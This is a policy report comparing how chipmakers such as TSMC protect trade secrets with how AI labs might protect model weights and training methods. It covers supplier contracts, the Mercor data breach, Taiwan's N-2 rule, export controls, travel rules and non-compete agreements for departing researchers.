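The company had already dismissed Chen Li-ming in 2025, but it did more once prosecutors charged it. On 24 December, about three weeks after the indictment, Tokyo Electron announced leadership changes at the Taiwan unit and promised to strengthen compliance and audits across the group. DIGITIMES reported that the company was replacing the unit's chairman and president. The timing suggests that liability gave managers a reason to supervise their staff, but 章 gives another reason, describing the changes as a gesture to TSMC, which apparently had not forgiven the company after its executives visited to make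 amends.

TSMC's displeasure was probably a bigger threat to Tokyo Electron than the fine, because losing orders for a new generation of machines would cost far more. The fine was under US$5 million, which is small for one of the world's largest makers of chip equipment, and Tokyo Electron had said that the affair had no impact on its financial results, according to Taipei Times.

Chen Li-ming got the stolen files from TSMC's own employees, not through the supplier's authorised access. A confidentiality agreement that covers only what the customer hands over would miss this kind of leak. An AI lab's contract should therefore also forbid the supplier's staff from seeking information through unofficial channels, and require the supplier to isolate and report anything it receives that way.

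The motive was commercial, and a lab's suppliers will have similar motives. A data-labelling firm would like to know which of its data improved the model, since it could then sell more of the same. A lab can reduce the temptation by giving each supplier regular feedback that leaves out the training method.

### What a lab's suppliers can see

The table shows roughly what each kind of supplier can learn. Actual access depends on the contract and the technical controls, so a lab would have to check each supplier separately.

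| Supplier | What it may see | Threat to weights | Threat to training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Files and programs on its machines, unless the lab encrypts them in use; the size and timing of training runs | High | High |
| Data-labelling firm | Instructions, example questions, marking schemes and finished answers | Low | High for methods that use its data |
| Outside evaluator | Unreleased models, and sometimes internal documents | Usually low | Moderate |
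| Software component | Anything that the program using it can read | Up to high | Up to high |
| Chip vendor | Fault reports, plans for future hardware, and code that it helps to speed up | Usually low | Moderate |

The chip vendor is the closest match to Tokyo Electron, because it sells specialised equipment to competing customers and may help them set it up. The cloud host has no real counterpart, because TSMC makes chips in its own fabs, while a lab that rents computers runs its newest models in somebody else's data centre.

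Outside evaluators need different terms from ordinary contractors, because a strict confidentiality agreement could stop them from warning the public about a dangerous model. Their contract should let them publish safety findings after a short check for secrets.

Software components are difficult to control by contract because many come from open-source projects. Volunteers often maintain these projects, and the licences disclaim responsibility for faults. A lab that pays nothing can't threaten to take its business elsewhere, so it has to inspect the code and limit what the code can access.

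### The Mercor breach

A lab can lose secrets through a supplier's supplier, as an attack in March 2026 showed. Hackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that programmers use to connect their software to many AI models. One of the companies they reached was Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that produces training data to order.

Mercor is one of a few companies that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs rely on for such data, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Meta stopped all work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated the breach, and other labs began to reassess their own projects. The Next Web (2026) reported that the attack had exposed sensitive information about how Meta and potentially several other clients train their models.

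A data supplier can learn a lot about how a lab trains its models without seeing their weights. Suppose a lab orders 5,000 answers to tax questions, with a marking scheme that gives extra credit for admitting uncertainty. Anyone who reads the order learns which skill the lab wants to improve, roughly how much data it thinks it needs and what behaviour it rewards. A competitor could copy the marking scheme without repeating the experiments that produced it.

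It is less clear how much the hackers learned. The Next Web, relaying WIRED, wrote that they "may have" taken the blueprints for leading models, but that does not show that a competitor received a working method. A few marking schemes would be worth much less than a complete record of how a lab combined them. Still, because Mercor served several labs, one successful attack put them all at risk.

The breach also led to lawsuits over personal data, including one class action covering more than 40,000 people. Other plaintiffs allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If that happened, a lab could find a competitor's secrets in its own training data, much as investigators found TSMC's in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage.

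In June 2025, journalists found that Scale AI, another data-labelling firm, had kept confidential instructions for clients' projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open. The instructions related to training methods. In November, OpenAI told customers that an attacker had taken data from Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed the use of OpenAI's website for developers. That data contained only customers' account details, including names and email addresses.

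A confidentiality agreement would not have kept the hackers out of Mercor. The lab could have kept its instructions on its own servers and let Mercor's workers read them there. Mercor could also have waited a few days before installing updates to outside software, since other users often discover malicious code soon after its release. This would also delay urgent security fixes, so someone has to decide which updates to install immediately.

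### Grading suppliers and choosing terms

No published procedure seems to adapt chipmakers' supplier rules to AI labs, so this one is a proposal. The lab first lists every company and software component that handles its secrets, including those its suppliers use. It then grades each by the worst leak it could cause rather than by the size of the contract, because a free software library on a server that holds secrets can expose more than an expensive consultant.

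| Grade | Worst plausible leak | Example | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Business information or customers' contact details | Website analytics company | Confidentiality agreement; send as little data as possible; prompt notice of a breach |
| B | One or more training methods | Data-labelling firm | Grade C terms; named staff; work on the lab's servers; the same rules for subcontractors; audits |
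| A | Weights, or most of the lab's methods | Cloud host | Grade B terms where they fit; encryption keys under the lab's control; logs of administrators' access; a tested plan for leaving |

When a software component comes with no contract, the lab has to rely on its own controls. For example, it can run the component without internet access or keep it off any machine that stores weights.

Suppose a lab hires a firm to mark 20,000 answers to programming questions. The marking scheme reflects months of experiments, so the firm gets grade B. Its workers log in to the lab's server, and each sees only the scheme for the questions they are marking. The lab doesn't tell the firm how it will combine the marks with other data. If hackers break into the firm's systems, they should find staff records and invoices but very few marking schemes.

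A worker could still photograph the screen, as Chen Li-ming did. The lab can vary the wording slightly in each person's copy so that it can trace a leaked photograph. It can also divide the work between two firms, although the marks may then be less consistent, and hackers will have two firms to target instead of one.

An audit should check whether people follow the rules. At Tokyo Electron Taiwan, an auditor would have learned more by searching the company's cloud storage for TSMC's confidentiality labels, using software that can read text in photographs, than by reading its written policy. The lab could ask for the same kind of search once a year and at the end of each project. An independent auditor may have to do the search, because the supplier can't let one customer look through another's files.

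The contract can also copy the Taiwanese rule on corporate liability. If the lab's material leaked from the supplier, the supplier would owe an agreed sum unless it could prove that it had taken the specific precautions listed in the contract. This gives the supplier a reason to keep records of training sessions, access checks and deletions. The sum has to be realistic because courts can reduce excessive penalties, as 章 warns about confidentiality clauses in Taiwan. A start-up may be unable to pay even a realistic sum, so the lab should ask whether it has insurance.

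American law also lets prosecutors charge a company for a crime that an employee commits at work and partly for the company's benefit. It has no direct equivalent of Taiwan's exemption for companies that did their utmost to prevent the crime, but prosecutors consider a company's compliance efforts when deciding whether to charge it. A contract lets the lab specify the necessary precautions in advance, without relying on a prosecutor to act.

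Labs should review a supplier's grade when its interests change. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, and other labs cut back their work with the firm. A contract should let the lab leave and demand the deletion of its material if a rival buys a large stake in the supplier. Individual employees can have conflicts of interest too. Tokyo Electron parted with a senior figure in its China business after discovering links to investors in emerging Chinese rivals, according to TrendForce's *TEL Fined $5M in TSMC Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The report does not connect the matter to TSMC's secrets, but the case is a good reason to ask suppliers' key staff about outside interests.

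### Bargaining with a host that is also a rival

TSMC can insist on strict terms because few companies buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, but its power is limited because few companies make them. Tokyo Electron's main competitors are Applied Materials and Lam Research (Taipei Times, *Taiwan charges Tokyo Electron in TSMC secrets theft case*, 2025). TSMC told the court that Tokyo Electron was a supplier and not a competitor, which suggests TSMC wanted to punish the theft without losing the supplier.

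Competition for TSMC's orders gives suppliers a strong reason to obey its rules, but it was also why Chen Li-ming wanted the secrets. A supplier's interest in keeping TSMC as a customer doesn't stop every employee with a sales target from breaking those rules.

Labs have some of the power over data-labelling firms that TSMC has over its suppliers. Meta stopped working with Mercor at once, though a long pause may hurt a lab because there are so few good firms to choose from. A lab can't easily leave a cloud host, because moving a large training operation requires thousands of available chips somewhere else.

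Anthropic buys computing power from companies that also invest in it or compete with it. Google, one of these suppliers, develops the competing Gemini models. It also owns about 14% of Anthropic, with a contractual cap of 15%, and in April 2026 committed up to $40 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that Amazon has also invested and has agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. In May Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That is $15 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's annual revenue rate of $47 billion at the time.

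An investor has a good reason to protect the lab. Fortune put Google's stake in Anthropic at about $135 billion, so a theft that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost Google $13.5 billion on paper. But Google still has a conflict of interest, because it might also gain from knowing how a competitor trains its models. An employee may also act against the company's interests, as happened at Tokyo Electron.

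These figures also show that a large lab has some bargaining power, since a host that expects $15 billion a year will probably listen to its security requests. Anthropic has spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, which gives it more room for error than a smaller lab, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. The analyst also distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has power and permits. This matters for bargaining because a lab can threaten to leave only if another provider has machines ready to use.

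Using more hosts improves a lab's bargaining position but creates more places where someone could steal the weights. If each host had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak each year, a lab with five hosts would face a yearly risk of almost 10%. The lab can avoid some of this risk by putting its newest weights on only one or two hosts and using the others for older models or for work that doesn't need the complete weights.

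When the host is a rival, technical controls protect a lab better than promises do. Confidential computing, described in the previous section, prevents the host's administrators from reading the weights even while the model is running. The lab still has to trust the chip's designer, because the designer's keys authenticate the hardware. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so a lab that rents those chips may be relying on its host for protection against that same host. It should ask for an independent review of the design.

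A lab has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract for new capacity and the least once its training run depends on the machines. It should settle access logs, inspection rights and control of the keys in the original agreement, and make later expansions conditional on passing a security review. Smaller labs have less to offer a host, but they could ask for a common standard, as chipmakers did with E187. A host may refuse a special request from one small customer but still adopt a standard that many customers want.

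## Keeping the leading work at home

When a lab chooses a cloud host, it also chooses the countries where its weights will be stored. Chipmakers make a similar choice when they build a fab, and the Taiwanese government has a say in TSMC's. TSMC makes chips in the United States and Japan, but it develops each new process in Taiwan and starts mass production there.

Most of TSMC's research staff work in Taiwan, according to Faa-Jeng Lin, a deputy minister at the National Science and Technology Council, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*. But the US expansion that TSMC announced in March 2025 includes a research centre, Taipei Times reported. In September 2026 there were reports that TSMC might build a second American site, possibly in Dallas. The science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, responded that the policy of keeping the company's research rooted in Taiwan would never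 change, according to SETN's *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區 吳誠文：根留台灣不會改變* (2026).

### The N-2 rule

Taiwan's N-2 rule requires TSMC to keep its overseas fabs at least two process nodes behind its newest node in Taiwan. N is the newest node, and N-1 is the one before it.

Officials call N-2 a principle and enforce it through the government's control of investment abroad. A Taiwanese company needs the economics ministry's approval to invest more than NT$1.5 billion (about US$46 million) abroad, and the ministry can refuse if the project would harm national security or economic development, Taiwan News reported. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* links the limit on TSMC's technology exports to Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Act. An amendment to the act also lets the government cancel an investment.

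The required gap has changed more than once. In early 2025 Kuo Jyh-huei, then economics minister, dismissed the two-generation limit as "old-time rules" and said companies should decide for themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad*. In March another minister said the government would apply N-1 to TSMC's new American investment (TVBS News, *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment*, 2025). By December Lin was telling legislators that the government followed N-2 (TVBS News, *Legislator questions Taiwan's technology export safeguards*, 2025).

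The United States, however, has been pushing to move chipmaking out of Taiwan. In February 2026 Taiwan rejected an American proposal to move 40% of its chip production to the US, calling it unrealistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Taiwan rejects U.S. push to relocate chipmaking production* (2026). In July President Trump said the US could have half of the chip market by the time he left office (Tseng, Lin and Chao, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). Two weeks later TSMC added US$100 billion to its plans for Arizona, including four more fabs for 2nm and more advanced processes, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026).

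Taiwan's Cabinet replied that the country would keep TSMC's most advanced technology and most of its capacity. TSMC's planned total in the United States is 12 plants (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026). It already runs 19 comparable plants in Taiwan and plans 13 more there (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). The economics ministry promised to prioritize keeping the largest capacity, the newest technology and the most complete supply chain in Taiwan (CNA, *台積電擴大投資美國 經濟部：確保台灣3個優先*, 2026). These promises are vaguer than N-2, because a one-node gap would also satisfy them.

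N-2 was probably still government policy in late 2026. Zuhair reported in *TSMC and Taiwan to Pour $500 Billion Into U.S. Chipmaking* that the rule remained in place after the January 2026 trade deal with the US. But the ministry reviews each investment separately, and by July 2026 it had approved TSMC's American investments six times, totaling US$44 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026). The rule's strictness depends on how officials count nodes.

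### What the rule would allow in 2027

TSMC plans to start mass production of 3nm chips at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027, earlier than it first intended (Focus Taiwan, 2026). To decide whether N-2 allows this, an official first has to identify the newest node in Taiwan.

Taiwan began mass production at 2nm in late 2025. The N2P and A16 (1.6nm) processes were due to follow in the second half of 2026. TSMC (2026) counts both as extensions of the 2nm family, and A14 (1.4nm), planned for 2028, as the next full node.

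| How the official counts | Newest node at home in 2027 | Newest node allowed abroad | Could Arizona make 3nm chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nodes in mass production | 2nm | 5nm, which includes 4nm | No |
| The same, but with A16 as a separate node | A16 | 3nm | Yes |
| Full nodes, including the one in development | A14 | 3nm | Yes |

Tom's Hardware points out the difference between the first two counts. The third is an inference from Lin's example that TSMC could take 1.6nm technology abroad only if it developed a 1.2nm or 1.4nm process in Taiwan. Lin didn't mention mass production of the newer process. The example is also less strict than the rule's name suggests, because 1.6nm is only one step behind 1.4nm.

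Once A14 reaches mass production, 3nm will be two full nodes behind and will qualify under any of these counts. So would the 3nm chips planned for TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which should come online in 2028. The ministry originally approved this fab for 6nm to 12nm chips and agreed to 3nm in March 2026 (Tseng and Shih, 2026, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*). On the strictest count, TSMC could not make 2nm chips in Arizona until it had a node beyond A14 in mass production in Taiwan.

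The gap looks larger when measured in years. TSMC has made 3nm chips in Taiwan since 2022, so the process will be about five years old when TSMC starts using it in Arizona. Taiwan News reported that Taiwan's representative in Japan has put the gap for TSMC's American production as a whole at about two and a half years.

### The core-technology list and the National Security Act

N-2 limits what TSMC can take abroad, and other laws deal with people who steal its technology. In December 2023, the National Science and Technology Council published a list of 22 "national core key technologies", including chip manufacturing at 14nm and below (TrendForce, *Taiwan Lists 22 Critical Technologies to Face Strict Controls*, 2023). In 2024 it proposed adding the design of high-performance AI chips (Taipei Times, 2024). The list grew from 32 to 42 items in November 2025 (Chuang and Chan, *Taiwan expands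 list of core national technologies to strengthen trade secret protection*).

Anyone who steals trade secrets about a listed technology can face charges under Taiwan's National Security Act. The legislature added two offences to the act in 2022, and they took effect once the first list was published, according to Chung's *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison*. The first is economic espionage, which means taking, using or disclosing such a secret for a foreign state, China, a hostile force or an organisation that one of them controls. The second is taking such a secret intending to use it outside Taiwan.

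The second offence need not involve a foreign government. An engineer who took a 2nm recipe to help a private company in Japan or the United States could commit it, even though both countries are friendly to Taiwan.

Under Taiwan's National Security Act, economic espionage carries a prison sentence of five to 12 years and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million, according to TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022). If the offender made more than the maximum fine, a court can raise the fine to between two and ten times the profit, according to Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act*. Attempts are also crimes, and courts can fine the offender's employer. Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit was the first company convicted under the act.

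A related law requires people who work on a listed technology with enough government funding, or who did so in the past three years, to get a committee's permission before visiting mainland China. ThePrint reported that the rule applies if subsidies paid for more than half of the technology. The law probably doesn't cover most of TSMC's engineers, because the company pays for most of its own research.

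### Why location protects a process

A fab's machines take years to install, so nobody can quickly copy a fab to another country. Even the owner finds it hard to move a manufacturing process to a new site. An advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps, and once the machines are in place, qualifying the production lines and increasing output can take up to a year, or longer for the most advanced chips, according to TrendForce (2025). Engineers have to check that each step gives the same result on the new site's machines.

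New processes also go wrong in ways the written recipe doesn't cover. When too many chips fail, the engineers running the line need to talk to the people who designed the process, and it helps if those people can walk over and look at the wafers. Chipmakers therefore have reason to keep development and early production together even if they aren't worried about theft. Doing so also means few people abroad learn the tacit knowledge behind the newest node.

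TSMC can keep its newest process at home because its older ones still sell. The first Arizona fab makes 4nm chips and is already contributing to profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). A thief who copied every file there would get a process that TSMC has already improved on twice in Taiwan.

Keeping the leading work at home doesn't prevent theft there. The people convicted of stealing TSMC's 2nm secrets photographed them in Taiwan. The location helped afterwards, because Taiwanese prosecutors could reach the suspects, the evidence and the supplier's local office.

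N-2 is also meant to preserve the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips, which many people in Taiwan see as a "silicon shield" that discourages a Chinese attack. Even if moving the newest process abroad posed no risk to trade secrets, the government would still have a reason to object.

### Why location protects a model less

These advantages mostly disappear with model weights. At one gigabit per second, the one-terabyte model from the earlier example would reach a data centre in another country in 2.2 hours. If the computers there are suitable, the copy works as well as the original straight away, without the year that a fab spends getting a process to work.

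Researchers also don't need to be near the machines that train a model. Someone in London can start a training run in Iowa, watch its progress and change its settings. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a large staff in California, while OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, have researchers in London and Zurich. People in several countries therefore already know the training methods and share the code that contains them. A lab could bring its most sensitive research back to one office but would probably lose some of the people who chose to work elsewhere.

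Old models are harder to sell than old chips. A carmaker that designs a part around a 28nm chip may order the same chip for ten years, because changing it means redesigning and retesting the part. A software company can often switch to a newer model by editing a line of code and running some tests. TSMC still earns nearly a third of its wafer revenue from its 7nm process, introduced in 2018, and older processes. A lab seems unlikely to earn that large a share from models eight or more years old.

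The country a data centre is in still matters against some attackers. A government can order a data centre on its territory to hand over a machine, or send agents into the building at night. A hacker working over the internet can do neither, and may find a badly run server in Ohio easier to break into than a well-run one in Norway. A lab should therefore consider both the country and how well the site is run.

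### What a lab could borrow, and what it would cost

The simplest practice for labs to copy is storing and running their strongest models' weights only in chosen countries. Customers elsewhere could still use the models, just as American companies can buy 2nm chips made in Taiwan. The distance would add little delay. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a question sent from Frankfurt to Virginia and its answer would spend roughly 65 milliseconds in transit, while the model usually takes seconds to write the answer.

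The bigger drawback is lost computing capacity. A lab that rules out a country gives up the chips and electricity available there, and both are scarce. It also loses customers who can't send their data abroad, such as hospitals that national rules require to keep patient records in the country.

For those customers, the lab could copy N-2 more directly and put an older model in the riskier country. But the rule would protect the lab far less than it protects TSMC. Full nodes now arrive about three years apart, so a process two nodes behind is five or six years old. If a lab releases a major model every four months, a model two generations behind is only eight months old. At the historical rate of progress, a rival could match that model with about half the computing power it originally took, so stealing it would still save a lot of work. Customers would also notice the delay, and a competitor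 with no such rule could offer them a better model.

A lab would do better to decide where to send a model based on what a thief would gain from it, rather than on its generation. It could send the model to riskier sites once freely available models were about as capable. Stealing it would then do little harm, but some customers would use the free models instead.

Sending a smaller model has a drawback that doesn't apply to older fabs: it is easier to steal. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 30 gigabytes. Under a limit of one megabit per second, a thief could copy it out in 2.8 days, compared with 93 days for the trillion-weight model. More thieves could also afford to run it. A small model is safe to send only if its abilities are modest, which they may not be if the lab trained it to imitate its best model.

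The lab could also use a new model internally for a few months before selling it. During that time competitors could not distil it, and the lab would not have to put the weights on the many machines that serve customers. The lab's own researchers would have a better tool than anyone else's, and that advantage might be worth more than the secrecy.

This could be the most expensive of these measures. If a new model would have raised Anthropic's $47 billion annual revenue rate by 10%, holding it back for three months would cost nearly $1.2 billion in sales. The delay would also prevent outsiders from testing a powerful model that was already in use. A limited release, such as the one Anthropic chose for Mythos 5, recovers some of the income and lets invited users look for problems, but each invited user is another route for a leak.

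These measures protect training methods much less. Keeping a method's documents and code in one country leaves fewer places where someone can steal them, but a researcher who knows the main idea can take it anywhere.

### Export controls on models

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put export controls on model weights for the first time. The controls covered models that had taken more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and whose weights were not public. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for close allies. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

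Like N-2, that framework controlled where valuable technology could be located. The main difference was that its threshold was fixed. N-2's limit advances whenever TSMC introduces a new node, but a fixed computing-power threshold covers more models as training runs grow, unless officials keep raising it.

The government went further on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

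The June order took a product off the market for 19 days, and keeping the weights in the US would not have prevented that. Taiwan has imposed nothing comparable on TSMC. Its N-2 rule restricts where the company may make its newest chips but leaves it free to sell them abroad. Taiwan's ministry can also review a fab long before it produces anything, because fabs take years to build, whereas a lab can put a finished model on sale worldwide in a day.

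A lab can prepare for another such order by keeping track of where every copy of its weights is and which country each customer is in. It needs this information to offer a narrower response, such as switching off one region or one group of users. The government may still insist on full withdrawal.

### Rules about travel and nationality

Training methods can leave in people's heads, so governments that want to keep the methods at home end up restricting the people who know them. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon after that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These limits apparently covered people at private companies, so they were broader than Taiwan's rule on government-funded work.

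If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, American export law can treat this as an export to the employee's home country. If the government ever controlled training methods in this way, a lab might need a licence before some of its researchers could read their colleagues' code.

The objection to such rules is that they would shut out people the labs need. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, a study by the Paulson Institute's research group MacroPolo, covers researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference. Among the top researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and the study covers people who publish, which many lab employees no longer do. Even so, a lab that excluded Chinese citizens would probably lose a large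 share of its best candidates, and some of them would go to work for its Chinese rivals.

Some people may leave before a lab adopts any formal rule. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that Anthropic's public statements about China accounted for about 40% of the decision to leave. This is one person's account, but colleagues with similar backgrounds may well have considered leaving for the same reason.

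Nationality is a poor guide to who will take secrets. The thefts from TSMC and Samsung described earlier began with the companies' own employees in their home countries, and commercial motives were enough to prompt them. Supporters of the rules still have a real concern, because a government can threaten a researcher's relatives at home, and the researcher may have no safe way to refuse.

Nationality rules also carry a legal risk for American labs. In 2023 General Motors paid a $365,000 penalty to settle the Justice Department's claim that the company's export-control checks discriminated against non-citizens. A company can follow export law without restricting all of its hiring by nationality.

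A lab would do better to base its restrictions on what people can access, whatever passport they hold. The few who can reach the newest weights or several top-graded compartments could travel with a blank laptop, lose remote access while abroad and tell the security team where they are going. Everyone should be able to report pressure from a government confidentially and without automatically losing their job, because a researcher who expects to be fired for reporting a threat has a strong reason to keep quiet.

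## Handling staff who leave for rivals

Access limits don't protect what employees already know when they resign. Chipmakers have dealt with departing engineers for decades, using contracts, pay and pressure on other employers. Their job is easier than an AI lab's because few of their staff leave.

### How many people leave

SK hynix, Samsung's main South Korean competitor in memory chips, lost 0.9% of its domestic staff in 2025, according to Jo (2026) in *Double-digit bonus payouts and expectations of a semiconductor boom*. Only 0.5% left by choice. From 2020 to 2024, annual turnover averaged 2.1% at Samsung and 2.3% at SK hynix, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung Semiconductor Turnover Rate in 1% Range*. A 10.1% figure for Samsung has also circulated, but it includes workers at factories in countries such as Vietnam and India, who change jobs more often.

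TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* gives a turnover rate of 2.9% for 2025, and 5.7% among employees in their first year. Even at 2.9%, roughly 2,600 of TSMC's 90,000 or so permanent employees leave each year.

AI labs don't publish their turnover. The closest substitute is data from Zeki, reported by Nolan in August 2026. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 such people for each one who left, Anthropic 22 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

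Hires per departure is not a turnover rate. If a lab stopped hiring, its ratio would drop to zero even if no more people left than before. But anyone who also knows how fast the lab is growing can make an estimate. Net growth equals hires minus departures. If a lab hires r people for each one who leaves, its net growth is (r − 1) times its departures, so:

departures = net growth ÷ (r − 1)

Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic. Dividing 97% by 4.7 suggests that OpenAI loses about 21% of its starting research staff each year. For Anthropic, dividing 152% by 21 gives about 7%.

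These estimates are very rough. The ratios are for 2025, while the growth rates seem to be averages since 2022. If OpenAI grew by only 50% in 2025, the estimate would fall to 11%. Dividing by the staff at the start of the year also raises the rate for a fast-growing lab. As a share of the average staff during the year, the rates are nearer 14% and 4%. The chipmakers' figures cover all employees, while Zeki's leave out managers and non-technical staff.

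OpenAI probably still loses researchers several times as fast as TSMC loses staff, while Anthropic's rate may not be far above TSMC's. Many people who leave a lab go straight to a competitor. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, left DeepMind for OpenAI. Within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein model AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* points out that such people bring judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments. Exit checks cannot stop departing staff from taking that judgment and experience to a rival.

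### What the law lets an employer forbid

A non-compete is a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. How useful it is depends on where the employee works.

| Place | Can an employer enforce a non-compete? | Longest term | Must the employer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Yes, if the employee had access to trade secrets and the terms are reasonable | Two years | Yes, at least half of the employee's average monthly wage |
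| South Korea | Yes, if a court finds it reasonable | No fixed limit; courts can shorten it | Not always, but payment helps the employer's case |
| California | No | – | – |
| Britain | Only if the employer shows that it is reasonable | No fixed limit; rarely more than 12 months | No |

Taiwan's Labor Standards Act has had a detailed rule on non-compete agreements since 2015. The employer must compensate the employee for the period after they leave, so it can't argue that a generous salary already included the payment.

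South Korean judges decide whether to enforce a non-compete based on factors including the employee's position, the length of the restriction, the payment for it and the interest the employer wants to protect. A 2022 law on strategic industries also lets companies sign agreements with designated specialists that limit moves to foreign competitors. Enforcement can come late. In early 2024 a Seoul court ordered a former SK hynix engineer to stop working for the American memory maker Micron or pay 10 million won a day, but only about five months of the two-year restriction remained.

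California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, does not enforce non-competes against employees. In 2023 it extended the ban to agreements signed elsewhere, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Some researchers in Britain have considered moving to California to escape their contracts. An English court could still rule against someone who stays in London, so the extension is most useful to those who move.

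British courts enforce a non-compete only if the employer can show that it is reasonable. Many people obey non-competes that a court might not enforce, partly because the losing side generally pays the winner's legal costs. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically lasting around six months, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025).

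The department asked for views on four changes: a limit on length, a complete ban, a ban below a certain salary, and a salary threshold combined with a limit on length. The consultation closed in February 2026. Only the complete ban, or a limit shorter than labs' current clauses, would make much difference to highly paid researchers. The law firm Withers reported that Britain's competition authority accepted in its response that these restrictions can serve a legitimate purpose, such as protecting confidential information.

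Northridge Law's *Proposals for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* suggests that if Britain banned non-competes, employers could lengthen notice periods and have departing staff spend them at home. This is garden leave in the strict sense, in which the person does no work but remains an employee, with full pay and a duty of loyalty. People also use the term for a non-compete during which the former employer keeps paying the person.

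A lab in California can offer the same arrangement, but the employee can turn down the money and join a rival immediately.

### Garden leave at DeepMind

Because DeepMind is based in London, it can use non-competes, which its Californian competitors can't. Former employees told Business Insider that six-month non-competes were common, including for some people who had worked on the Gemini models, and that senior researchers had agreed to a year. DeepMind keeps paying their salaries during the non-compete, according to heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes "selectively".

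Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that someone at DeepMind contacted him every week "in despair" about how to escape these terms. He was also in a position to hire them, so his account isn't neutral. But a former employee also complained to Business Insider that few employers want to hire someone who can't start for a year.

### What the delay is worth

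Whether garden leave is worth its cost depends on how quickly the departing researcher's knowledge goes out of date. Labs could estimate this from the historical rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, at which the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months.

Suppose a researcher leaves with a method that halves the computing power needed for a given result. On the first day, the method is twice as efficient as the rival's. If the rival's methods improve at the historical rate while the researcher stays at home, after six months the rival needs only 1/1.68 of the computing power it needed before. The old method's edge has shrunk to 2 ÷ 1.68, or about 1.2 times, and it disappears after eight months.

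| Time since the researcher left | Edge if needs halve every 8 months | Edge if needs halve every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.2 times | None |
| 12 months | None | None |

The delay can be worth a lot of money. If the rival's next training run would cost $200 million, getting the method immediately would save it $100 million. After six months, the rival's own improvements would have cut the cost to $119 million, so the method would save only $19 million. Six months' leave for a researcher who earns $1 million a year costs $500,000, so it would pay for itself even if there were only a 1% chance that the rival would otherwise have used the method.

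The calculation assumes that the rival's own improvements replace the method. If they work alongside it, the method stays twice as good until someone else discovers it, and the leave only delays the rival's gain. Bigger advances also last longer. A method that cuts computing needs to a quarter would still have a 1.4-fold edge after a year.

Progress has been faster in 2026 than the historical rate, which makes long leave harder to justify. If computing needs now halve every four months, a method loses as much of its edge during a three-month leave as it did in six months before, and anything beyond four months adds nothing. Researchers also fall further behind the field with each month at home. A standard term of 12 months therefore causes more resentment while giving the lab little extra protection. The lab would do better to set the term by the review dates of the register entries the person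 has opened, with three months as a starting point.

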